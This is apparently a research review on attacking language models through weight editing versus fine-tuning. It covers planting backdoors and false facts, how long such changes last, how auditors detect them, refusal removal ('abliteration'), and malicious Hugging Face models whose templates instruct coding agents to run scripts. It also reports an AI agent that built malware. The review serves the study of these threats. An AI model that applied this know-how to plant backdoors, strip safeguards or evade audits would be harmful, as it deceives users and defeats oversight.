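In *DualEdit*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used BadEdit as a baseline on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, with a trigger meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. It succeeded on 46% to 67% of prompts, compared with 4% to 31% before editing, and their own newer editing attack generally did better. The retest used a different task, so its figures don't directly contradict these, but the *DualEdit* results show that editing can still plant working backdoors in fairly recent models. BadEdit's near-perfect scores seem specific to particular models and easy tasks, and its near-zero scores may not generalize either.

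### How fine-tuned backdoors did in the same tests

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also reports backdoors planted in the same three models by fine-tuning. One was meant to make the model insert a particular harmless line of code into its answer to any request about the programming language Python. The researchers trained on 52,000 examples, of which 1% were poisoned. The line appeared in 64% to 72% of answers about Python and in at most 1.5% of answers about comparable topics.

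This is much better than BadEdit's 0% to 40%, but the comparison isn't fair. The fine-tune trained every weight in the model and used about 520 poisoned examples, while BadEdit needs fifteen. Inserting a line of code is also a different task from changing a label, so nobody can tell from these numbers how the two methods would compare on the same target.

Other fine-tuning attacks in the paper gave very different results. With 10% of the training data poisoned, models trained to mention a fast-food brand in all kinds of answers did so only 4% to 7% of the time. Backdoors planted in one language never carried over to another. The researchers also trained five models to download malicious software when a phrase appeared in the instructions. With half the training examples poisoned, all five did so whenever the phrase appeared, but four also did so in 70% to 100% of cases without it. With fewer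 poisoned examples, the success rate ranged from 0% to 90%.

One fine-tune meant to make the models negative about Joe Biden made them positive instead. The researchers suggest that the model that wrote the poisoned examples, or the one that scored the results, may have been responsible. Either way, this is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single reproduction in the paper, including the one of BadEdit. Fine-tuning was more dependable than editing in some of these tests, but an attacker using either would need to check the result and probably try more than once.

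### Planted facts fade under later training

People who download a model often fine-tune it, which may remove what an attacker planted. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* with 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. Several of these researchers had also argued for treating editing as a separate threat, so they had no obvious motive to make edits look weak.

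They wrote at least 100 facts into a model and then fine-tuned it on commonsense questions unrelated to those facts. The table shows the share of edits that worked before and after fine-tuning, for batches of 100 facts from zsRE. On this benchmark, an edit counts as working only if the planted answer is the model's top choice.

| Model | Editing method | Before later training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
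|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 97% | 68% | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93% | 58% | 22% |

The share of edits that fine-tuning removes varies widely. Full fine-tuning removed almost none of the successful edits from GPT-J but about three quarters of them from Llama 2. LoRA removed more than full fine-tuning in GPT-J and much less in Llama 2. The result probably depends on training settings as well as on the model, so a single survival rate for edits would be misleading. Larger batches of edits often lost more. With 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, LoRA lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points, three times the loss for 100 edits.

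Cheng and colleagues compared the models' internal states to find out why edits fade. Fine-tuning moved those states much further than editing had, and in a direction almost at right angles to the edit. On this account, later training overwhelms the edit with larger changes rather than reversing it.

Cheng and colleagues suggest another reason why AlphaEdit's changes are often more fragile than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit protects old facts by putting new ones in little-used directions, which later training can easily overwrite because nothing else depends on them. If this is right, the feature that makes an edit precise also makes it easy to remove, which would weaken the claim that editing gives attackers both precision and durability. But they offer this only as a possible explanation, and MEMIT's edits to Llama 2 faded just as badly under full fine-tuning.

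Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, ran a test closer to a covert attack, because they made most of their edits one at a time. They planted 50 false facts in GPT-2 XL and compared them with 100 facts the model had learned in its original training. They then trained the model further on web text, factual statements, film-review classification, or instructions with answers. They removed texts containing the main words of the questions or their true answers, so the training data neither contradicted the planted facts nor reinforced the genuine ones.

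The planted facts still faded more than the genuine ones, which the models continued to get right about 80% of the time. This happened even though the model gave the planted answers a probability above 99% right after editing, compared with around 60% for the genuine facts. Wen and Zhang found a similar pattern when they tested training on instructions in Llama 3 8B.

Wen and Zhang also tested ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer as an editing method, and its facts faded too. These facts survived further training on web text, classification and instructions better than ROME's did, but survived training on other factual statements less well. Those statements had the same format as ROME's edits, which Wen and Zhang suspect helped ROME. Neither method was more durable overall, and the comparison shows that a fact planted by a simple fine-tune may not survive either.

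Wen and Zhang think that genuine facts last because the model was trained on them in many different wordings, whereas an edit relies on one wording and a few layers. If so, changes made by synthetic document fine-tuning should last longer, because it uses tens of thousands of varied documents. But Slocum and colleagues, who used this method, mainly tested it by challenging the model in conversation rather than by training it further, and neither of these two studies of later training included it.

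### When the falsehood goes, the truth doesn't come back

Further training can erase an edit without restoring the correct answer. Wen and Zhang edited GPT-2 XL to say that Apple had developed Windows Mobile 6.5, then trained it on web text. The probability of "Apple" fell from 99% to 30% in less than half a pass over the data. After two passes, the model's most likely answer was "Intel", followed by "Nokia" and "Google". "Microsoft", the correct answer and the model's first choice before the edit, was not among the top three.

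Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing. In one case, an edit moved a man's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and later training changed the answer to "London". They also noticed that edits tended to survive when the target was a common word, such as "English" or "piano", and to disappear when it was a rarer one, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. This comes from reading examples, so it is only a hint, but it suggests that an attacker who wanted a lasting falsehood would do better with a common answer.

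If the edit fades during later fine-tuning, it fails an attacker who wants people to hear one particular lie, but an attacker who only wants the model to be unreliable on a subject may not mind. A downstream user therefore can't conclude that fine-tuning has repaired a tampered model just because the planted answer is gone.

The two studies conflict on whether edits survive better when later training leaves the edited layer unchanged. Wen and Zhang found that they did, and that edits survived about as well as genuine facts when training changed only the last few of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Cheng and colleagues report that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training the whole model. However, their figures for training the whole of Llama 2 in that comparison match the ones they give elsewhere for GPT-2 XL, so they may have mixed up the two models. Wen and Zhang's result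 is therefore safer to rely on.

### Are triggers more durable than facts?

These results seem to conflict with BadEdit, whose backdoors still worked on at least 82% of triggered inputs after further training. Li and colleagues chose triggers that almost never occur in ordinary text, so that training on clean data wouldn't remove the backdoor. This reasoning is plausible, since training seldom changes a model's response to inputs that are missing from the training data. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Wen and Zhang also kept the words of their edited facts out of the later training data, and those facts faded anyway.

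BadEdit's durability may have as much to do with the two older models it was tested on as with triggers. Li and colleagues tested the method, which builds on MEMIT, on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Cheng and colleagues found that MEMIT's edits survived full fine-tuning almost untouched in both models. In Llama 2, full fine-tuning cut the success rate of MEMIT edits from 86% to 23%. BadEdit's durability therefore needs testing on newer models.

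Backdoors also have an easier test to pass. To mark a film review as negative, the model only has to give "Negative" a higher probability than "Positive", and both are common words. On zsRE, a planted fact has to be more likely than every other possible answer. When Cheng and colleagues used CounterFact, which has an easier two-answer test, the loss from 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J shrank from 30 points to about 5. BadEdit also writes its trigger into the model from fifteen different contexts, whereas ROME writes a fact from one sentence with varied openings. If variety makes knowledge last, as Wen and Zhang suspect, the backdoor should last longer than the fact.

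Fine-tuned triggers can last too, so none of this is special to editing. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested a fine-tuned backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests after a long sentence in the style of Shakespeare. The researchers then trained five models on 50 examples of refusing such requests. The backdoor's success rate rose from 82% to 88% on the instruction-trained Llama with 3 billion weights, and from 64% to 72% on the Qwen base model. Neither model complied with harmful requests without the trigger. On the instruction-trained Qwen model, the same training cut the rate from 56% to 6%.

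The other two results are less useful because those models no longer behaved differently enough with and without the trigger for the backdoor to be hidden. The 1-billion-weight Llama complied with most harmful requests even without the trigger, and the 3-billion-weight base model complied with all of them after the extra training. Fifty examples is also a small amount of training compared with what a company might use to adapt a model. Still, the backdoor clearly survived in two cases, which weakens the idea that an attacker must edit the weights directly to plant a lasting one.

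## Is an edited model harder to detect than a fine-tuned one?

Writers who call editing stealthy can mean any of three things. An edited model may keep its normal scores on general benchmarks. Its weights and activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) may show few traces of the change. Or its publisher may have a plausible account of where the model came from, so nobody thinks to check. Youssef and colleagues mean roughly the first, but evidence of normal scores doesn't support the other two claims.

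Editing has shown no clear advantage over narrow fine-tuning on benchmarks. Someone with the original weights can probably read an edit more easily than a fine-tune. Without those weights, it is unclear which is harder to detect, because nobody seems to have run the same detector on edits and fine-tunes with the same target.

### What normal scores prove

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026), the test of malicious edits mentioned earlier, found that no average score on four benchmarks fell by more than 1.5 percentage points after ROME edits or 2.4 points after fine-tuning, and several scores rose. The mathematics results deserve little trust because they list an unedited Llama 2 7B at 92%, but the other three benchmarks show the same pattern.

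Unchanged scores show that the model's average ability on the benchmark's questions has survived. They say very little about whether someone has planted a claim, because hardly any of the questions touch it. Suppose one possible audit question in 100,000 touches the planted claim, and an auditor asks 10,000 questions at random. The chance that at least one of them touches it is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

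The auditor would need about 300,000 random questions for a 95% chance of asking about the edited fact. This estimate is optimistic, because the model must also give the planted answer and the auditor must recognise it as false.

The formula doesn't depend on how the attacker planted the claim, so a narrow fine-tune that affects one question in 100,000 is exactly as hard to find as an edit that affects the same share. The method matters only if it changes that share, for instance by leaking into neighbouring subjects. The dispute about precision therefore matters for detection too. Plain fine-tuning leaks more than ROME and should be easier to catch by asking questions, but a fine-tune that protects neighbouring facts might not be.

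Random questions are also a poor way to audit. If the auditor suspects an edit about vaccines, and one vaccine question in 100 touches the edited claim, about 300 questions give a 95% chance of hitting it. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that closer questioning would help. They asked edited models questions that the edit should not have affected and that the models had answered correctly before. After ROME edits, only 42% of those answers survived in Llama 3 8B, 50% in Mistral 7B and 41% in Qwen2.5 7B. ROME disturbed many answers even though its benchmark scores barely changed, but this part of the study has no fine-tuned models for comparison.

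### A proof for one kind of edit

*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical bound on how often ordinary questions set off one kind of edit, which changes the answer to a single chosen prompt. The method takes over one neuron in an MLP by replacing one row of the first weight matrix with a detector for the trigger prompt, and the matching column of the second matrix with a vector that produces the new answer. The detector compares the model's internal vector at the end of a prompt with the one for the trigger, and gives almost no signal unless the two are nearly identical.

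The bound depends on how spread out the internal vectors of different prompts are. Let x and y be the vectors for two prompts drawn independently from the same distribution. Sutton and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension of that distribution as

n = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and P is a probability. If prompts rarely have similar vectors, P is small and n is large. The theorem says that a random prompt sets off the edit with probability at most 2^(−(1 + n)/2), with δ = 2θ(θ − 2) for a detector threshold θ.

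Substituting the definition of n simplifies the bound to the square root of P. The experiments used a θ of 0.005, which makes δ about −0.02. For vectors of length one, P is then the chance that two random prompts have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. If one pair in a million is that similar, a random prompt has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off the edit. A companion theorem gives the same kind of bound when the audit prompt is fixed and the trigger is random.

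The stealth proof assumes that test prompts come from the assumed distribution, so it doesn't cover an auditor who has a reason to ask about the right subject. It also needs an estimate of P. Sutton and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, which form about 400 million ordered pairs. If even one pair were too close, the bound would be one in 20,000, so a sample of that size can't directly support a much stronger guarantee. In tests, edits in the middle and later layers of Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba did better than the worst case, and virtually no other prompt in the test sets activated the detector.

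The theorem also does not apply to the methods most editing attacks use. Sutton and colleagues point out that a ROME or MEMIT edit affects the internal representation of every input, so no such guarantee seems possible. This is consistent with the leak described earlier. An edit triggered by only one prompt would suit a backdoor, but it would be nearly useless for spreading a medical falsehood, because people phrase their questions differently.

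The theorem concerns prompts and says nothing about comparing weights. Someone with the original file would see the replaced row and column at once.

### Reading an edit from the change in weights

A defender who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect model's weights. After a ROME edit, the difference is zero everywhere except in one matrix, where it has rank one. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that a small modification isn't necessarily indistinguishable, and that a defender with a trusted copy can measure the difference directly.

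The difference also reveals the subject of the edit. ROME adds L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ to the matrix, where k is the key for the subject. Multiplying this difference by C gives Lkᵀ, in which every row is a multiple of k. In the two-dimensional example, where C was the identity, the update had rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), both multiples of the edited key (1, 0).

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* turns this into a procedure for recovering edits. The investigator starts with a list of candidate subjects, runs each one through the original model to get its key, and checks how well that key fits the directions recovered from the difference. MEMIT and AlphaEdit write many facts at once, and the investigator can tell how many from the rank of the difference. In batches of 10 to 100 edits to GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the procedure found between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects on average.

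The defender next has to find which fact about the subject the edit changed. An edit makes the model unusually certain of its new answer, so the defender looks for the question on which the model's uncertainty has dropped most. For MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the right question was in the top 20 candidates at least 94% of the time and came first in 35% to 57% of cases. For zsRE, it was in the top 20 only 55% to 90% of the time. The defender then asks both models the question to get the original answer and the planted one.

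The researchers present this mainly as a privacy attack, since developers also use editing to remove personal data, but they note that auditors could use the attack to check whether an update does what its publisher claims. An auditor would have to know or guess the editing method and have a list of candidates that includes the right subject and question. The matrix C is less of an obstacle, since a rough estimate from 100 samples was enough for MEMIT.

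For 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 3, the procedure found 99% of the edited subjects with access to the weights, but 43% to 45% with only the two models' outputs. On small batches of MEMIT edits in GPT-J, the two versions did about equally well.

### Traces of a narrow fine-tune

Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices, and the difference from the original model follows no simple formula, but a defender can still learn a good deal from it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty of the 33 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, the method that planted falsehoods most deeply in Slocum and colleagues' tests.

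The researchers fed 10,000 passages of ordinary web text to the original and the fine-tuned model, and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens. The passages had nothing to do with the planted facts, yet the difference reflected the training data. When the researchers translated it into words, they got terms such as "culinary" for a model trained on false baking advice. Adding an enlarged copy of the difference to the model's activations as it wrote made its output resemble the training documents.

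They then gave these clues to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The details were harder to recover. The agent with the clues gave a largely accurate description for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1%. An auditor who learns only that a model was trained on baking still has to find out that it now recommends 450°F, but a few hundred questions about baking may be enough.

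These traces seem to come from narrow training data. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left few or none, and the traces weakened when the data was more varied. A defender who finds no trace therefore can't rule out a careful fine-tune. The study didn't include edits from methods such as ROME. Such an edit should hardly change the activations on unrelated web text, so this test would probably work less well on edits than on fine-tunes. Subtracting the weights should work better on edits.

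*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the weight difference to catch backdoors in use. The method breaks the difference in each matrix into rank-one pieces and keeps the 20 largest, on the theory that they correspond to the behaviour fine-tuning added. While the model runs, a monitor tracks how strongly the model's activations line up with each of these directions and raises an alarm when a value falls outside the range seen so far.

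In eight of nine setups, with backdoors planted by LoRA, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of answers to triggered prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words were common in ordinary traffic. False alarms stayed below 1%. On the backdoors planted by reinforcement learning, a rival method based only on the model's behaviour caught 0.3% to 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

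The monitor should also work on a ROME edit, since the edited weights differ from the originals by a single rank-one matrix, but Zhong and Raghunathan tested only changes made by gradient training. It also can't detect the behaviour until the trigger appears. When they used the method to audit models in advance, it found only behaviour that appeared in the sample of conversations they fed it, the same problem as with the 10,000 random questions.

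AI models can now inspect weights, with modest success so far. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave language models a base model and two fine-tuned adapters as plain text, with no way to run them, and asked which adapter was malicious. OpenAI's Astra chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases, and random guessing would do at least that well about 1% of the time. A smaller Qwen model got 14 right, no better than chance. No model could find the trigger or describe the malicious behaviour. In another test, where the poisoned model was the clean one with a little extra training, Astra mostly pointed to the weights for the end-of-text token and concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early.

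### When the original is missing

A user who downloads an unfamiliar model may not know which version it came from, or may be unable to get a trusted copy of that version. Researchers have studied this situation more for edits than for fine-tunes, and they have found several ways to detect edits.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states and output probabilities to tell edited facts from unedited ones. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of edited facts found with the share of flagged facts that were actually edited. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the scores were 91% to 98% for ROME and 74% to 89% for MEMIT, but only 54% to 81% for meta-learning editors such as MEND. Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME and MEMIT are easier to detect because they make the model abnormally confident about the edited fact. The classifiers needed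 only 126 training examples. They also worked about as well on instruction-tuned relatives of the models they were trained on, so a defender can train a classifier on a public base model.

However, the classifiers need a list of facts to check, and high scores on a balanced test can mislead when edits are rare. For ROME edits in GPT-J, the best result implies false alarms on about 1.4% of unedited facts, assuming half the test set was edited. A defender who checked 10,000 facts in a model with one malicious edit would very probably catch the edit, but would also get about 140 false alarms. The defender also has to know the editing method. When Mao and colleagues trained a similar classifier, it didn't generalise well to methods it had not seen. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves facts planted by fine-tuning to future work, so its scores can't show whether edited facts are easier to detect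 than fine-tuned ones.

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, some of the same researchers (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later tried to recover the planted answer from the edited matrix alone, without a list of facts. They made 600 edited copies of the matrix and put them into the model one at a time, training other weights in the same layer so that the model would respond to a fixed, meaningless input with the answer planted in that copy. The trained model could then recover planted answers from edited matrices it had never seen. They also removed the largest rank-one components of an edited matrix, where they expected the edit to be concentrated, to see whether the model would return to its original answer. The table shows the results for single ROME edits.

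| Model | Planted answer recovered | Recovered for unfamiliar kinds of fact | Original answer restored, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99% | 99.7% | 95% |
| GPT-J | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 91% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 87% | 63% |

The results are worse for the newer models, where the edit stands out less from the rest of the matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component of the edited matrix pointed almost exactly along the edit, with a similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was 0.20. These tests also assume that the defender knows which matrix to examine.

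The same idea can be used to check roughly whether a matrix has been edited at all. The researchers removed more and more of its largest pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave to ordinary Wikipedia text. GPT-J averaged 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones, and Llama 3 averaged 1.84 and 1.36. They don't report how often this check would classify a single model correctly, and it might often fail when the gap is as small as Llama 3's.

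*Lazare, veni foras* (2026), which plants backdoors by reprogramming dormant neurons, comes closest to a realistic test. Two AI auditors each received one full model at a time from a set of 114 edited and 103 clean ones. They could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no original to compare it with and no hint about the attack. OpenAI's Astra judged 73% of the edited models to be edited and reached no decision on the rest. It also reached no decision on nearly all the clean models, so it could raise suspicion but hardly ever clear a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 96 of the clean models, but caught only 56% of the edited ones and wrongly cleared 47 of them.

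Detection methods designed for fine-tuned models can become much less effective without the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method directly to a model's weights, instead of to the difference between its weights and the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

### A plausible history

Comparing hashes doesn't help with a model that its publisher openly describes as fine-tuned, such as the news summariser in Youssef and colleagues' scenario. Everyone expects that model to have different weights, somewhat different benchmark scores and new behaviours.

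If the advertised training changes a model's weights by F and an undeclared change adds E, a defender who compares the published model with the original sees only F + E. To isolate E, the defender would need F, which only the publisher has. This is equally true whether E is a ROME edit or the result of a few hundred extra training examples. An edit also becomes harder to read, because the sum no longer has the low rank of the edit alone. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* assumes access to the weights from immediately before and after the edit, and an outsider wouldn't have the weights from before it.

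A narrow change can still be detectable when it is mixed with a broad one. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with five false facts in two models, this time comparing each fine-tuned chatbot with the base model from before chat training. Their agent did about as well as before, even though the difference between the models now included all of the chat training. That result is for fine-tuned falsehoods, and an edit confined to one matrix might be harder or easier to detect.

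Some kinds of release make the defender's work easier. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* points out that if the publisher shares a LoRA adapter as a separate file, the whole change is in one small component that a user can inspect or leave out. The adapter could still be malicious. If a publisher also released the model from just before the last change, others could check that change alone.

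## Which attackers gain from editing, and which do not?

What an attacker gains from editing, beyond what fine-tuning offers, depends on their access to the model and what they want from it. Someone who has downloaded the model can change it in any way and take as long as they like. An intruder on another organisation's server may be able to change only a few weights, and someone who supplies training data never changes the weights directly.

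| Attacker | Can they fine-tune instead? | What editing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person who wants a model without refusals | Yes | Convenience: automated tools, no harmful answers to collect, less damage to ordinary answers |
| Publisher of a model with a planted claim | Yes | Possibly fewer side effects for one short claim, but a shallower falsehood |
| Publisher of a model with a backdoor | Yes | A smaller data requirement, with unreliable results on newer models |
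| Insider or intruder who can replace the model's files | Yes, in advance if they can get a copy | A few minutes at most |
| Intruder who can flip only a few bits in memory | Not on the deployed copy | A real new capability, but not one that ROME or similar methods provide |
| Person who controls only training data, or uses a fine-tuning service | Yes, it is their only route | Nothing, because they cannot edit |

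### A model without refusals

Outside laboratories, people use direct editing mainly to remove refusals. A model's refusals depend on a fairly small and identifiable part of its internal activity, and the edit changes the weights to suppress that activity. Automated tools can do the whole job. Young notes that it takes a single GPU and doesn't require end-to-end gradient training or harmful answers for the model to imitate.

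10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) shows the effect of automating the edit. It counted 3,471 original models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had removed the safeguards. Until November 2025, about 89 new ones appeared each month. Then a free tool reduced the edit to a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. In early 2026, that tool produced 54% of the new models. Its users were also more likely to publish more than one model: 49% published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning. These numbers are approximate, since a language model sorted the models without human checks and a fifth of them carried no sign of how their makers had altered them. Still, they suggest that many people find the edit easier than a fine-tune.

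Lermen and colleagues had already achieved the same result by fine-tuning in 2023, before abliteration came into use. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models that people had made by fine-tuning, abliteration, compression or merging models. That total overstates how many models had their safeguards removed, because it includes some that never had any. One of these, the original Mistral-7B-v0.1, had been downloaded more than 19 million times.

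It is also unclear whether more edited models have led to more misuse. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The number of new applications began to rise faster in mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared. The researchers link the rise to Ollama, a program and model library that makes it easy to run models on one's own computer. A shortage of edited models therefore doesn't seem to have held developers back, although the data end too soon after the tool's release to rule out a later effect. Dolphin, the most widely used family of uncensored models, accounted for 30% of the applications. When the company Venice.ai commissioned a new version, Dolphin's creator combined fine-tuning with a direct edit.

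Better safety training might have made refusals harder to remove, and the developer of one removal method reports that older methods increasingly fail on new models. In November 2026, Young tested whether refusals had become harder to remove, using five pairs of older and newer models: two pairs from Qwen and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. Young applied four or five removal methods to each model, then used an automatic judge to count how many of 972 harmful prompts the model still refused.

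Removal had not become uniformly harder. Averaged over the established methods, the newer model in each pair kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one. With a recent method that fits the weight change by numerical optimisation, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Someone who wants an uncensored model can try several methods and keep the best result, so the table shows the lowest refusal rate any method achieved.

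| Pair | Older model, before | Older model, best edit | Newer model, before | Newer model, best edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32B and 27B | 76.8% | 3.9% | 89.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemma, 27B and 31B | 88.3% | 26.6% | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| OLMo, 32B and 32B | 83.2% | 3.6% | 84.1% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small, 22B and 24B | 55.7% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 4.0% |
| Small Qwen, 7B and 4B | 72.1% | 4.7% | 88.5% | 18.0% |

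In four pairs the newer model kept more refusals than the older one, but no newer model refused more than 18% of the prompts after the edit that worked best on it. Several of these gaps may be due to chance, because Young ran each method only once on each of the larger models, and repeated runs on the small pair suggested a standard deviation of about 9 points. The choice of method mattered at least as much as the age of the model. One method left the newer Gemma refusing slightly more than it had before the edit, while another removed nearly all its refusals. *Leveraging Association Context Retrieval in Knowledge Editing to Build White-Box Attacks* reports that methods designed for editing facts can also weaken refusals, although a newer model resisted them more than older ones did.

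Young also tested eight edited versions of five of these models, all published by other people. Four refused fewer prompts than Young's best edit of the same model. A public version of the newer Qwen refused 1.4% of the prompts and one of the newer OLMo refused 0.7%, with average capability within a point of the original's. A private user may therefore need neither method, because other people have already published edited models.

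Editing is a more convenient way than fine-tuning to produce an uncensored model, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that it preserves ordinary answers better. But removing refusals does not teach a model anything. Young cites an experiment in which a simple edit of this kind raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. An attacker who wants a model to become better at a harmful task has to train it, and Lin, Li and colleagues describe fine-tuning on harmful material for that purpose.

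### Publishing a false claim or a backdoor

An attacker who publishes a model with a planted claim gains little from editing methods. They have the weights, time to test the result and often a plausible reason for having changed the model, so nothing prevents them from fine-tuning. ROME might disturb neighbouring facts less if the claim is one short answer, but synthetic document fine-tuning is the better choice if the claim should shape whole conversations.

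The way models spread would help the attacker with either method. Volunteers compress popular models to run on ordinary computers and publish the copies under their own accounts. 10a Labs found 8,164 such copies of uncensored models, an average of 2.4 for each original, and three accounts had made 52% of them. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. Some of this work is semi-automated, so a planted claim would probably pass into the copies without anyone examining it. Removing the original would leave the copies online. Compression also changes a model's hash even when nobody has tampered with the model, so comparing hashes, the simplest test for counterfeits, doesn't work on these files.

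A backdoor needs more preparation, because it is useful only if a particular victim deploys the model and the attacker can get the trigger into its input. In the bank loan example, the attacker has to persuade the bank to adopt the model, then submit an application containing the trigger. Someone willing to do that can probably collect a few hundred poisoned examples, so BadEdit's small data requirement is a minor advantage. The attacker would also have to test the backdoor thoroughly, because BadEdit's results on newer models are unreliable, and might end up fine-tuning anyway.

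Youssef and colleagues rate a malicious editing attack as highly likely for every group they consider, from companies that build models to people who only read the output. They base these ratings on each group's skills and habits, not on a record of attacks.

### What altered models on public hubs contained

No one is publicly known to have edited facts in a model to deceive its users. The nearest case is PoisonGPT, a 2023 company demonstration in which an edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin write that Hugging Face disabled their model because they had publicly admitted it was malicious. The Hugging Face page now carries a notice that the repository broke the platform's rules. The case shows that an edited model could get onto the site, but not that anyone would have discovered it without the announcement.

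Attackers have used model-sharing sites to distribute ordinary malicious software. A Russian news report, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, October 2026), described a large campaign of counterfeit models on Hugging Face that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

The following month, the security company JFrog found a supposed fine-tune of Llama 3.2 whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had built the fake and then run it on its own machine, exposing the agent's credentials. Neither this fake nor a second one from the same account contained any weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day,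 and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

A third case involved models that people could run. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. In two of them, the attacker had added a program for remotely controlling Windows computers to the model file, after the weights. The attacker later changed the chat template, a short script that formats each prompt before the model receives it, so that the model began its replies with a command to unpack and run the program.

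The other three models had templates that told AI coding agents to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that this happened whenever the user typed "What is". This is a backdoor with a trigger, and the attacker created it by changing the template, without editing or fine-tuning the weights. It would work with any model that follows instructions well enough.

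The five models had names that described them as uncensored or abliterated, so the likely victims were people looking for a model without refusals. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available on Ollama, with 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of the known malicious file. Comparing hashes works well when defenders already know which file is malicious.

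The lack of known attacks that alter a model's facts is weak evidence that none have happened. Stolen passwords and hijacked computers leave traces that security companies know to look for, but a scan for hidden programs and suspicious templates would not flag a model that gives one wrong answer about a vaccine. The absence does count against the view that editing attacks are already common, and the recorded attackers had easier ways to make money. It is not evidence that attackers prefer fine-tuning to editing, since none of these incidents involved a claim planted by fine-tuning either.

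### Intruders with limited write access

Having a copy of a model's weights is different from being able to change the copy that other people use. An attacker may be able to fine-tune a public model at home but unable to install the result on the victim's server. For a deployed model, the sceptics' premise that anyone who can edit can also fine-tune does not separate these two kinds of access.

Editing's speed doesn't matter if the attacker can replace the model's files with a copy fine-tuned in advance. If the weights are secret, an employee who can't take a copy home has to change the model on site, and editing may save a few minutes. But fine-tuning a small model can also take only minutes, so the time saved would rarely decide whether the attack succeeds.

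Some attackers can change data in a computer's memory without having access to its files. They exploit Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips that store each bit as an electrical charge. If a program reads one row of the chip again and again, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until a bit flips. A program with no special privileges can sometimes use this to damage another program's data, including the weights of a model running on the same machine.

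In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) used this fault for a targeted attack. They searched for the fewest bit flips that would make a model give chosen wrong answers to two questions, one about the first president of the United States and one about the world's highest mountain. The search also penalised damage to unrelated tasks. Qwen3-8B needed three or four flipped bits, a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model needed seven, and Llama 3.1 8B needed thirteen or fourteen.

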